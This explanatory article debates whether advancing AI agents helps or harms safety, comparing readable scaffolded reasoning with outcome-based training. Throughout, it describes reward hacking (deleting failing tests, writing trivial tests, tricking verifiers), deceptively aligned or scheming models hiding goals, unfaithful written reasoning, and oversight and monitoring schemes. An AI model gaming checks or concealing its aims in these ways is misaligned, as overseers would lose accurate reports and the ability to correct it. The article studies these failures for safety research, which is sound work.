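# Should Safety-Focused Researchers Help Advance AI Agents? Readable Reasoning versus Training for Results

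## What does advancing AI agents mean, and where is the trade-off?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool, and using the result to choose the next one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working "with little to no human oversight". Organisations already use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents.

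Researchers who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control, disagree about whether they should help make agents better. Some point out that an agent can work in steps that people can read. Others answer that companies make agents good mainly by training them to get results, which leaves people with less to read and makes the agents pursue their goals more single-mindedly. Each description is accurate about a different part of an agent.

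### Models, scaffolds and written reasoning

A modern agent is built around a foundation model, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many different tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report. For a language model, most of this first training, called pre-training, consists of predicting text. The model receives part of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its next prediction slightly better. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Engineers didn't choose them one by one, and reading through the numbers reveals almost nothing about what the model will do.

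Developers follow this with post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods as further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works or a sum is right. The report also says that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger.

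A language model computes for longer mostly by writing more. It can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, too little for something like a long division. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in producing every later token, and so do much more computation in total. The text a model writes on its way to an answer or action is called its chain of thought.

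The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered straight away said "sugar cube" and confidently justified each line. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on a coffee bean. A reader can follow the second model's reasoning and see where it might have gone wrong. It is harder to tell whether the written steps actually produced the answer.

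A foundation model on its own turns text into more text and retains nothing between calls. To work as an agent, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds it prompts, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the term for every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than weights, including the standing instructions placed before each request. Some engineers say "harness" instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, but the difference matters little for the safety debate.

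*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent at time *t* as having weights θₜ and a scaffold Σₜ, and its behaviour depends jointly on both. People can therefore improve an agent by changing either one, and much of the disagreement is about which they will change.

### How an agent fixes a bug

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a short session with its programming agent, Claude Code, in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are small programs that check whether the code in that file works correctly.

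The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model cannot run anything itself, so it responds with a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the model's next input. In its second turn, the model requests two files, the faulty code and the tests, and the scaffold adds their contents too.

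The model now has to work out what is wrong. A chain of thought helps here because the model can write out what each test expects, compare that with what the code does, and arrive at a repair. In the third turn, it requests an edit to the code and another run of the tests, and all three pass. Its last output is a sentence reporting the fix. The scaffold then stops because that output contains no tool request.

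People can step in at several points. The user can cap the number of turns; a limit of two would have ended this session before the edit. A developer can add a check that inspects each tool request before it runs and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the software also saves every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file. Anyone with access to that file can review the session afterwards.

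Suppose the agent had instead opened the test file and deleted the three checks that failed. No test would fail, and the agent's closing message could be the same. Someone who only looked for failures would miss the deletion, but someone who read the record would see it. Deleting the checks is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

How much of the record people can read depends on who they are. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold's instructions to the model are in a public code repository, but the model's reasoning reaches the user's machine as a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version that also contains an encrypted item. An outsider can therefore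 study all of this scaffold but only part of the reasoning.

### Where the goal-directedness comes from

A freshly pre-trained model continues text without pursuing a goal such as fixing a bug. The agent in the example does act steadily towards a goal, and in 2023 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked where such goal-directed behaviour comes from. He found three possible sources, which can also combine.

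One is imitation. The training text is full of people pursuing goals, and if a prompt reads like the notes of an engineer looking for a bug, the model will tend to continue as that engineer would. Cotton-Barratt considered this mostly a side issue, because it seemed unlikely to produce especially competent agents without deliberate effort.

Training can also select for goal-directedness, and this was the source that worried him. If developers repeatedly reward a model for completing tasks, they strengthen whatever inside it helps to complete them. A general tendency to plan, persist and work around obstacles helps with nearly all tasks, so training can strengthen that tendency without the developers describing it or even knowing it is there.

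A programmer can instead write the goal into the scaffold. This software states an objective in the prompt, asks the model for a plan, splits the plan into smaller jobs and gives each one to a separate call of the model. Cotton-Barratt considered this the promising route because the agent's goal and sub-goals are then written as sentences.

Sentences are easy to inspect and change. A Claude Code user keeps a project's instructions in a text file and can rewrite them at any time. In an experiment in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers kept the underlying model fixed and added one short instruction that encouraged the agent to stop and report difficulties. Average scores rose on two tests, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze, and shifted slightly in no consistent direction on a third, Terminal-Bench. Anyone can read that instruction, form a view about why it helps, and remove it.

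By contrast, a tendency produced by training is spread across billions of weights, with no written goal to read or edit. Researchers have partial methods for studying a model's internals, but none that simply shows what the model is aiming at. A developer who dislikes the tendency can retrain the model and test whether its behaviour has changed, but only in situations that someone thought to test.

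A written goal doesn't make the whole agent readable, because the scaffold exposes only what passes between calls of the model, not the work inside each call. Cotton-Barratt hoped that each hidden piece would be much less agent-like than the whole. He saw that a model with goals from its training could spoil this, because it might have an incentive to misrepresent its own thoughts when placed inside a readable scaffold. He also worried that if developers picked a scaffold by heavy automated search on one narrow task, the winning design might pursue the task in ways that its messages don't express.

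In practice, an agent's ability comes from a mix of sources, and much of it comes from training. Reid and colleagues call a scaffold necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent. They write that the agents companies now use get much of their ability from targeted development at the organisations that train the models, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Programming suits this method particularly well because a computer can test the output and errors show up quickly.

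The trade-off is between an agent's strength and its legibility. If a developer puts the goals and the division of labour into the scaffold, people can read and edit them, but the agent may be weaker. Training the model for results can make the agent stronger, but it moves more of what drives the agent into the weights. How much strength a developer must give up for legibility, and whether they can get most of both, are empirical questions.

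### Five things that "supporting agents" can mean

"Advancing agents" covers at least five activities that affect different parts of the system, though people argue about it as if it were one. The table applies each activity to the bug-fixing agent.

| Kind of work | What it would involve for the bug-fixing agent | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing what agents can do | Measuring which bugs the agent can fix and where it fails, and releasing the results | What people know |
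| Improving scaffolds | Giving the agent better instructions, tools or memory | The text and code around the model |
| Process-based training | Rewarding each step according to an overseer's judgement of it, whatever the step leads to | The weights |
| Outcome-based training | Rewarding the agent when the tests pass, however it got there | The weights |
| Building frontier agents inside a company | Joining a team that develops the strongest agents | Potentially all of the above, and the company's pace |

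The two kinds of training look similar because both use reinforcement learning to change the weights, but they lead to different rewards for deleting the tests. An overseer who judges each step would give the deletion a low score, provided they notice it and understand what it does. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the agent would receive the full reward.

Publishing results does not change the agent, but it informs the agent's competitors as well as governments and safety researchers. A better scaffold makes the agent more capable through the part that people can read, and if its designer releases it, others can use it with their own models. A researcher inside a company has less control over which methods are combined. Someone might join to work on process-based training, only for colleagues to apply outcome-based training to the same model soon afterwards.

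The activities in the table also overlap. A report on what an agent can do is hard to interpret without some description of how its scaffold works, and that description may help another team build a better scaffold. Still, a person could reasonably support the first activity in the table and reject the last, so a single verdict on "agents" would leave out most of what a researcher has to decide.

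### Who started the argument

The debate in this form goes back to Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). On 31 July 2023 he published *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested what AI models could do and had to decide how much of its findings to release. The team later became the independent nonprofit METR.

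Christiano mainly argued that publishing information about what models and agents can and cannot do reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He also tentatively made the more contentious claim that speeding up agents built from language models seemed neutral or maybe positive. He thought such agents work through steps people can understand, and that neglecting them now would leave an overhang, meaning unused potential that a small later investment could release quickly. He was still hesitant about accelerating agents on purpose, and advised against doing it as safety work because ordinary AI developers would make the same improvements anyway.

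Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that sharing information was probably still good, but that the case for agents was based on a mistaken view of them. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, which would make them hard to audit or align. Other commenters supported publication but were unsure about acceleration. One wanted to rely on imitation and written reasoning, and have governments prohibit advanced reinforcement learning. An older proposal is to build oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, instead of agents.

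## Why would agents built from readable steps be safer?

Christiano thought most existing worries about an AI takeover came from one way of building powerful systems, in which developers train a single large model end to end until it scores well and accept whatever inner workings result. By comparison, agents built from many language model calls, with ordinary English passed between them, looked unusually safe to him. His argument has four premises.

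1. At each step, the agent does something that a person who understood the goal would rate highly.
2. Nobody has to turn the goal into a number for the agent to maximise.
3. A good scaffold gets a given level of ability out of a weaker model, and a weaker model is less likely to deceive its developers.
4. When people split a task into parts they understand, they can see more of what the system is doing and have more places to intervene.

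He concluded that, at a fixed level of capability, relying more on such agents and less on larger models makes people safer.

### Human judgement at every step

Christiano's example was AutoGPT, a program released in March 2023 that repeatedly prompts a language model to plan and carry out a task. The model has learned from human text and human ratings, so at each turn it tends to propose what a sensible person with that goal would do next. Its guess about human judgement therefore filters every action. Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. In the bug-fixing session, deleting the failing tests would be quicker than repairing the code, but an agent that imitates a good engineer at each step wouldn't delete them, because a good engineer wouldn't.

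The lack of a numerical target matters because reward hacking needs a number to exploit. A developer who trains by trial and error needs a score that a computer can calculate, whereas an AutoGPT user just types a sentence. The score nearly always leaves out something the developer cares about. Christiano suggested that agents could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. That did not hold for the agents companies later built. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) recounts how reward hacking took new and subtler forms in models trained on checkable rewards.

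The premise about weaker models concerns deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers didn't intend, but behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will let it keep those goals and act on them later. To do this, a model must understand its own situation and plan without writing the plan down. Christiano tied the danger to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. For example, a week of engineering work might be done by a huge model that does nearly all of it internally, or by a smaller model whose scaffold divides the work into a few hundred jobs and stores the result of each. The smaller model might be incapable of scheming even though the whole system gets as much done. The premise implies that using weaker models lowers the risk, but nobody knows how capable a model must be before it can scheme, so the size of the reduction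 is unknown.

Splitting up the task also helps with failures nobody has anticipated, because people can step in between calls. A reviewer could check the agent's diagnosis of the bug before allowing the edit. If one model did everything internally, the reviewer would see only the finished code.

Christiano also had a longer plan, which he had favoured for about seven years. A model that thinks at length, splits up a hard problem and checks the pieces will reach better answers than it could give straight away. Developers can then train the model to produce those better answers directly, a step called distillation, and repeat the cycle with the improved model. For distillation, he preferred process-based training to simply imitating the better answers. He thought the two were about equally safe, but guessed that process-based training would cut the chance of falling hopelessly behind competitors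 by perhaps 30%. He still thought there was a good chance that process-based training would be too weak, in which case developers would need new techniques or would have to carefully include outcomes in the training.

### Safer than what?

"At a fixed level of capability" is easy to skip over, and the practical question depends on it. Write R(C, s) for the risk from a system with capability C that gets a share s of that capability from a readable scaffold. Christiano claims that R falls as s rises while C stays the same. Someone who improves a scaffold raises both, so the change in risk is roughly

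ΔR ≈ (∂R/∂C)·ΔC + (∂R/∂s)·Δs.

If more capable systems are more dangerous, greater capability increases the risk, while readability reduces it. The four premises do not settle which effect is larger.

If a team gives an existing model a better memory and the resulting agent can run a small company's accounts, that agent is probably safer than a bigger model that could do the accounts unaided. But the realistic alternative may be last month's agent, which couldn't do the accounts at all. Someone may also put a bigger model into the same scaffold next year.

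Christiano "would be hesitant about deliberately accelerating" agents to improve safety because success would draw investment into AI generally and shorten the time left to prepare. His tentative optimism relied partly on his separate argument about overhang. The readability argument on its own supports reaching a given level of capability through readable steps rather than training for results, but it doesn't show that reaching that level sooner is good.

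### Goals written as sentences

That summer, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) developed the case further in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They argued that language agents ease three long-standing problems in alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A language agent, in their sense, has a language model at its core and text files that hold its beliefs, desires, plans and observations as ordinary sentences.

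Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals. The program records what the resident observes, has the language model score each memory for importance, and uses the important ones to generate a plan for the next day, which it adds to the same record. A resident called Sam Moore wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him. Anyone can find the reason for his behaviour by reading his record.

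**Reward misspecification** happens when the reward a designer writes down differs from what the designer wants. Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm learned to flip the red brick over, which raises the underside without stacking anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would instead tell a language agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones. The agent's language model has learned enough about bricks and English to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it over.

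They say the same about a boat-racing game in which an agent, rewarded for hitting targets along the course, circled a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly. They suggest simply telling the agent to try to win the race. Çağatan and Zhao ran a similar test. In their text version, arrow tiles mark a circuit on a small grid, and an agent can collect reward by repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow. A hidden score tracks laps, which are what the designer wanted. Most of their tests withheld the goal, but in one comparison they told the model Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its average hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A sibling model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42, close to the maximum, without being given any goal.

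Stating the goal therefore helped a great deal, but the model still scored less than half as much as the related model. Some of the shortfall may be because the model was bad at the task. Before the researchers stated the goal, its visible reward was also well below zero, so it was not having much success at gaming the score either. This was one model on one toy task, but it suggests that an agent needs to both understand a written goal and be good at pursuing it.

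**Goal misgeneralisation** can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in other situations. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys, in mazes with many chests and few keys. In new mazes with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. Picking up a key had nearly always led to reward in training, and nothing had taught the agents that keys were useful only for opening chests.

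Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to avoid this, because a user can write in its instructions that the goal is to open chests and that keys are useful for doing so. The underlying model has already learned how keys and locks work. Similarly, training an agent to find a yellow diagonal line leaves it unclear whether the colour or the shape matters, but a user can tell a language agent which one does.

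This answer covers the goal in the file, but not goals that the language model may have picked up from its own training. The two philosophers give an example. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and the model then gave a helpful answer about how to steal without getting caught. It seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the request was harmful. Process-based training has a similar problem. If an overseer rewards every step that looks good, the agent may learn to make steps look good. A commenter on the paper compared such an agent to a consultant who aims for polite applause at the end of the presentation, when the client needs someone who cares about the business.

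**Uninterpretability** means that people can't tell why a system does what it does. The philosophers compare language agents with humans. Nobody can read a person's neurons, but we predict and judge each other well enough by talking about beliefs and desires. A language agent keeps its equivalents of beliefs and desires in a file, and its scaffold makes it act on them. The philosophers accept that the underlying network stays obscure, but they think people can mostly work around this, as they do with one another.

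A reader on LessWrong objected that English words in a file need not mean what they seem to mean. For example, a programmer could write a scaffold that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting. The philosophers replied that someone who knows the scaffold can still work out what each stored sentence does. That is a fair answer for ordinary software, but it helps less if the encoding is in the model's weights, where there is no program to inspect.

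Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal why it scored well, as another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid tests shows. One tile, marked I, can shut the agent down, and the hidden score is high if the agent doesn't resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored extremely well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it. After the shutdown, it wrote that the object "must have been picked up". The score alone would have suggested that the model accepts being switched off. Readable reasoning doesn't correct an agent's behavior by itself, though. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but kept doing it.

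*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating agents, still makes the argument from plain language, claiming that objectives in language are inherently closer to human intent. Its point about debugging is persuasive, because a manager can review "minimize delivery time while avoiding collisions" far more easily than a list of numerical weights. But the same passage also counts training on verifiable results as a source of aligned behaviour, and this is the kind of training critics of agents worry about most.

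### What the model underneath might be doing

Cotton-Barratt's worry about a model with hidden goals inside a readable scaffold applies to language agents too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, GPT-10, running an agent that someone has asked to organise a Valentine's Day party. The model might write a plan that secretly serves its own ends.

They gave several reasons not to worry much. The model receives only narrow questions, such as how important a certain memory is, and isn't told that its outputs control an agent. It also has no information about how the scaffold works, so it couldn't choose answers that steer the agent toward a goal of its own. And its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could follow a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people can read them. As further protection, developers could keep an older model such as GPT-4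 at the core and improve the memory and tools around it, or have GPT-4 grade every plan for danger and block the dangerous ones.

A critic on LessWrong found most of these points weak. A capable model could guess that it was inside an agent. A prompt that lists the model's own most likely ideas and explains why each one failed would reveal this. The model also might not need to leave notes if it reaches the same secret plan whenever it sees similar circumstances.

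The critic's case has since become stronger. A programming agent's prompts now list its tools, and developers train the model on agent tasks, so it can easily learn what it is part of. Companies also haven't followed the proposal to keep an older model at the core, because they upgrade the model and the scaffold together. Having a second model check each plan is still useful, even if the first model knows what it is part of.

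One of the philosophers answered a similar objection by narrowing the claim. He wrote that some language agents may be no safer than systems built by ordinary reinforcement learning, but that this didn't undermine the paper, whose point was that safer designs exist. The narrower claim is much easier to defend but less reassuring, since it leaves open which designs companies will choose.

The written reasons may also not be the real ones, even if the model isn't scheming. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was B. The models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and argued for it without mentioning the hint. An agent that reasons like this could write a tidy plan without recording its real cause anywhere in its files.

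Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake in a small check they ran with similar prompts. The first point seems wrong for any agent that works outside a laboratory, because agents read emails, web pages and users' opinions all day, and many of these hint at what someone would like to hear. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of current models is generally easy to monitor, but warns that this may stop being true.

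The journal version adds a case in which a language agent meets something no human has written about. The agent is mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, when it finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. The authors concede a real danger that it would keep mining. They add that a human might do the same, and that the agent would probably still leave intelligible reasons for its choice. But because the agent is out of contact, nobody could read those reasons until the damage was done.

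### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also tried to estimate how much difference language agents would make. They started from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. They dropped the premises about whether anyone will build the AI systems in question, and asked how likely a catastrophe is once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. By AGI they mean an agent that can form and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Four premises remain, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

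| Premise | Carlsmith | Larger revision | Smaller revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI that does | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
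| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

Written goals are supposed to lower the first two probabilities by making agents easier to align. Readable plans are supposed to lower the third, because people or simple monitoring software could catch an agent that was planning to seize power. For the larger revision, the authors treat each "very substantial" reduction as tenfold and the "moderate" one as a halving, which makes the final risk 200 times smaller. For the smaller revision, they use cuts of 50% and 25%, which reduce the risk by a factor of about five. Elsewhere they put the reduction at roughly tenfold. They offer these figures as illustrations and say they found precise probabilities hard to assign.

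The paper's starting figure of 10% is open to doubt. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, so someone who shared his later view would start well above the paper's figure.

The multiplication is also open to doubt. The probability that power-seeking gets out of hand applies only to worlds where safe systems proved hard to build and some systems did seek power. In many of those worlds, written goals have already failed to make alignment easy, or developers have built something else, so it seems odd to rely on readable files as heavily there as before. If that probability stays at Carlsmith's 0.4, the larger revision gives about 0.5% and the smaller one about 3.7%. Both are still real reductions, but 0.5% is ten times the earlier figure of 0.05%.

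### How much depends on adoption

A safe design reduces risk only if people use it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their revised probabilities already combine their judgements of how safe language agents are and how likely developers are to deploy them. These judgements are worth considering separately.

Let p be the chance that readable agents prevail, and suppose that the risk is 1.9% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall risk is then

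p × 1.9% + (1 − p) × 10%.

With p at 20%, the total is 0.38% + 8%, or about 8.4%. Lowering the 1.9% to 0.05% only reduces the total to 8.0%. When adoption is unlikely, making readable agents even safer hardly changes the result.

Suppose readable agents carried no risk, while the risk from everything else stayed at 10%. For the overall risk to be 1.9%, readable agents would need an 81% chance of prevailing. For it to be 0.05%, they would need a 99.5% chance. Anyone who accepts the lower figure is therefore making a very confident forecast about the AI industry, as well as a claim about safety.

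The philosophers had reasons for optimism about language agents. They expected these agents to plan better than their rivals and to be easier to use, because people can talk to them. They thought that governments, companies and consumers would all prefer systems that can explain themselves, and that the safety benefits would attract investment. But they also saw that language agents could struggle with tasks that take practical know-how or experiment, which would give developers a reason to invest in reinforcement learning instead. The paper treats language agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning as competing kinds of system. A modern programming agent is both, since it writes its notes in English and runs on a model trained for results. It's therefore no longer clear what it would mean for readable agents to "prevail".

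### Designing for readability

Brendon Wong, who was developing his own design, argued in 2023 that researchers should deliberately build readable agents instead of hoping the market would supply them. He called this approach "safety-first cognitive architectures". An architecture here is a set of specialised parts, which may be AI models, ordinary programs or people, that act intelligently together.

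Wong uses "agency" to mean the process of getting from a goal to an action. Different parts of the agent should propose plans, choose between them, carry them out and judge the results, so that no single model controls the whole process. Cognition covers functions such as memory. A database can store memories outside the model, which lets people read and correct them, or stop the agent from keeping any between tasks. Thinking is the reasoning itself, and it is the hardest to expose because so much of it happens inside the model. Wong suggested breaking it into small questions for separate model calls, and giving some of it to conventional software that follows explicit rules.

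He thought AutoGPT met this standard only in part. Its memory was separate and readable, but the model typically wrote the whole plan in a single call, without explaining it, and carried out each task in another single call. Users could choose to approve every action, but they couldn't see the smaller decisions made within a call. Running a model in a loop that produces readable English is therefore only a first step towards the kind of agent Christiano had in mind.

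Wong built on the "open agency" model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. In this model, people prompt AI systems with a goal, and the systems propose various plans. Independent critics help people choose one, and separate workers carry it out in small stages with fixed budgets and deadlines. The plans have to be intelligible because other components must act on them, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler did not think ordinary agents built on language models fit this description, and called them "opaque, unitary, and perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI.

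Wong believed that such designs could match or beat less safe ones, but his evidence was thin. He pointed out that databases are more reliable than a model's memory, and that a finance start-up where he had worked needed to break analysis into smaller steps before GPT-4 could do it well. He also admitted that the extra calls might cost much more. Readable designs may have a more fundamental disadvantage, because each hand-off forces the system to compress what it has worked out into words, and a competitor that lets the parts share an unreadable memory may get there faster. Separating the parts doesn't guarantee safety either. Parts that each look harmless may be harmful together, and if several of them run on the same scheming model, they may cover for one another.

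If the drawbacks turned out to be small, Wong's proposal would encourage companies to adopt safer agents, which the philosophers' forecast could not do. He hoped that a safe architecture able to do most office work would give companies less reason to build anything riskier.

### What if alignment becomes easy for everyone?

In the best-known published reply to the philosophers, *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) accepts that language agents are easier to align and objects to them for that reason. Yum points out that an agent that faithfully follows plain instructions will also follow a terrorist's. People who could never have designed a reward function could still tell such an agent what to do. Readable plans might even encourage a cautious criminal group, because it could check that its system was doing what it wanted.

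Yum then argued that the harm would probably outweigh the good. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, can't be undone. Malicious users also skip the testing and regulation that slow down medical products, and destroying something is generally easier than keeping it going. He admitted this part was speculative, and thought it too rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely.

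In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agreed that misuse is a serious danger but rejected how Yum had weighed AI's possible benefits, such as cancer detection, against its possible harms, such as surveillance. Kirk-Giannini replied that most of these benefits and harms will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, so the right comparison is between a world with the alignment method and the same world without it. Yum's list of harms also left out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to prevent.

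He is right about the method, and his correction also matters for the 1.9% and 0.05% figures, which cover only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. The original paper excluded deliberate misuse, so the total risk could fall by much less than it does in the table, or even rise. Neither philosopher has estimated the risk from misuse.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have defended several challenges to the idea that humanity will survive powerful AI by aligning it. One is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Writing an agent's goal in a file doesn't obviously solve this problem, since a conflicting goal could form in the model that reads the file.

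Even in 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini addressed their advice only to people already investing in AI capabilities, who they said should put the money into language agents rather than reinforcement learning or ever larger models. They said they were not recommending work to make agents more capable, and that it might be safer not to develop agents at all.

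## What happens when agents are trained to get results?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted companies to fund language agents instead of reinforcement learning. Companies combined the two, and now train the models inside their agents by rewarding them for completing tasks.

### Forty actions and one score

*Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, describes the training loop. The agent works much as it does in ordinary use, except that an isolated computer called a sandbox runs its commands. When the attempt ends, a program called a verifier computes the reward. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a small model could take up to 40 actions on each programming task. It earned a reward of 1 if hidden tests passed at the end, and 0 for every action before that.

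Suppose a developer trains the bug-fixing agent this way. The model makes eight attempts at the same bug, and three of them end with the verifier reporting success. A common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage", which determines how strongly the algorithm adjusts the weights in response to that attempt. The mean reward is 3/8, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failures less likely. It repeats this over thousands of tasks.

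A successful attempt may contain hundreds of lines of reasoning, and every line gets the same +1.29, including the wrong turns. If one of the three successful attempts tricked the verifier, the trick and the reasoning that led to it also get +1.29.

The formula has no term for how readable the reasoning is. Training makes clear reasoning more likely if it helps to reach the result, but it would do the same for a private shorthand that helped just as much. The formula also has no term for the intended goal. A model that tries to repair the code and a model that tries to satisfy the verifier receive the same reward whenever both succeed, and the second receives more wherever the verifier has a gap. Because outcome-based training neither rewards nor penalizes readability itself, it does not counteract other pressures on the text, such as a penalty for length.

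It also doesn't correct itself. If all eight attempts use the same trick, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) saw this happen in their own runs. Their models ended up cheating on nearly every attempt and stayed that way.

Developers know that verifiers have gaps and try to close them. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. When a task involved changing existing software, the agent got no reward if it broke any feature covered by the tests. On the problems it could solve only after training, the model avoided several bad habits, such as dropping a requirement or testing only the cases its code already handled. Training with a careful verifier can therefore produce conduct that people want, but each safeguard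 blocks only the kinds of cheating that its designers thought of.

### Rewarding the step instead

Process-based training scores an agent on an overseer's judgement of each step instead of on the final result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming task, built at Google DeepMind, that shows how much difference this makes and why it isn't enough by itself.

The agent reads a request in English, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much they cover. The code's score depends on the share of the agent's own tests it passes. The agent can therefore cheat by writing tests that are correct but far too easy. If all ten have the same right answer, code that always returns that answer passes them all.

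Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that come later:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later on. The training algorithm looks one step ahead, and any longer view has to come from the overseer. The table uses made-up scores, with γ = 1, to show what each method would teach the agent about writing tests.

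| What the agent does | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes varied tests, then code that passes most of them | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Writes easy tests that all have the same answer, then code that returns it | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Writes wrong tests, then code that passes them | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

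Ordinary training gives the agent a reason to prefer easy tests, but MONA does not, even though the overseer never notices that the tests are easy.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method. The models trained the ordinary way earned high rewards but wrote code that did badly on better, held-out tests. The MONA models earned less reward but did better on those tests. Both methods scored each step in the same way, so scoring the steps was not enough to prevent the cheating. The developer also had to stop rewards for later steps from reinforcing earlier ones. Process-based training, Christiano's preferred method, needs this condition, which is easy to miss.

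MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the same task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

The method also limits performance, because an overseer can only approve of actions whose purpose it understands. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They recommend MONA for later systems rather than today's, because developers can mostly still detect and patch cheating in current ones.

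An obvious remedy is to let the overseer see what happened before it gives approval, but when the researchers tried a version of this in a loan application task, the agent went back to cheating. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as the approval depends more on results.

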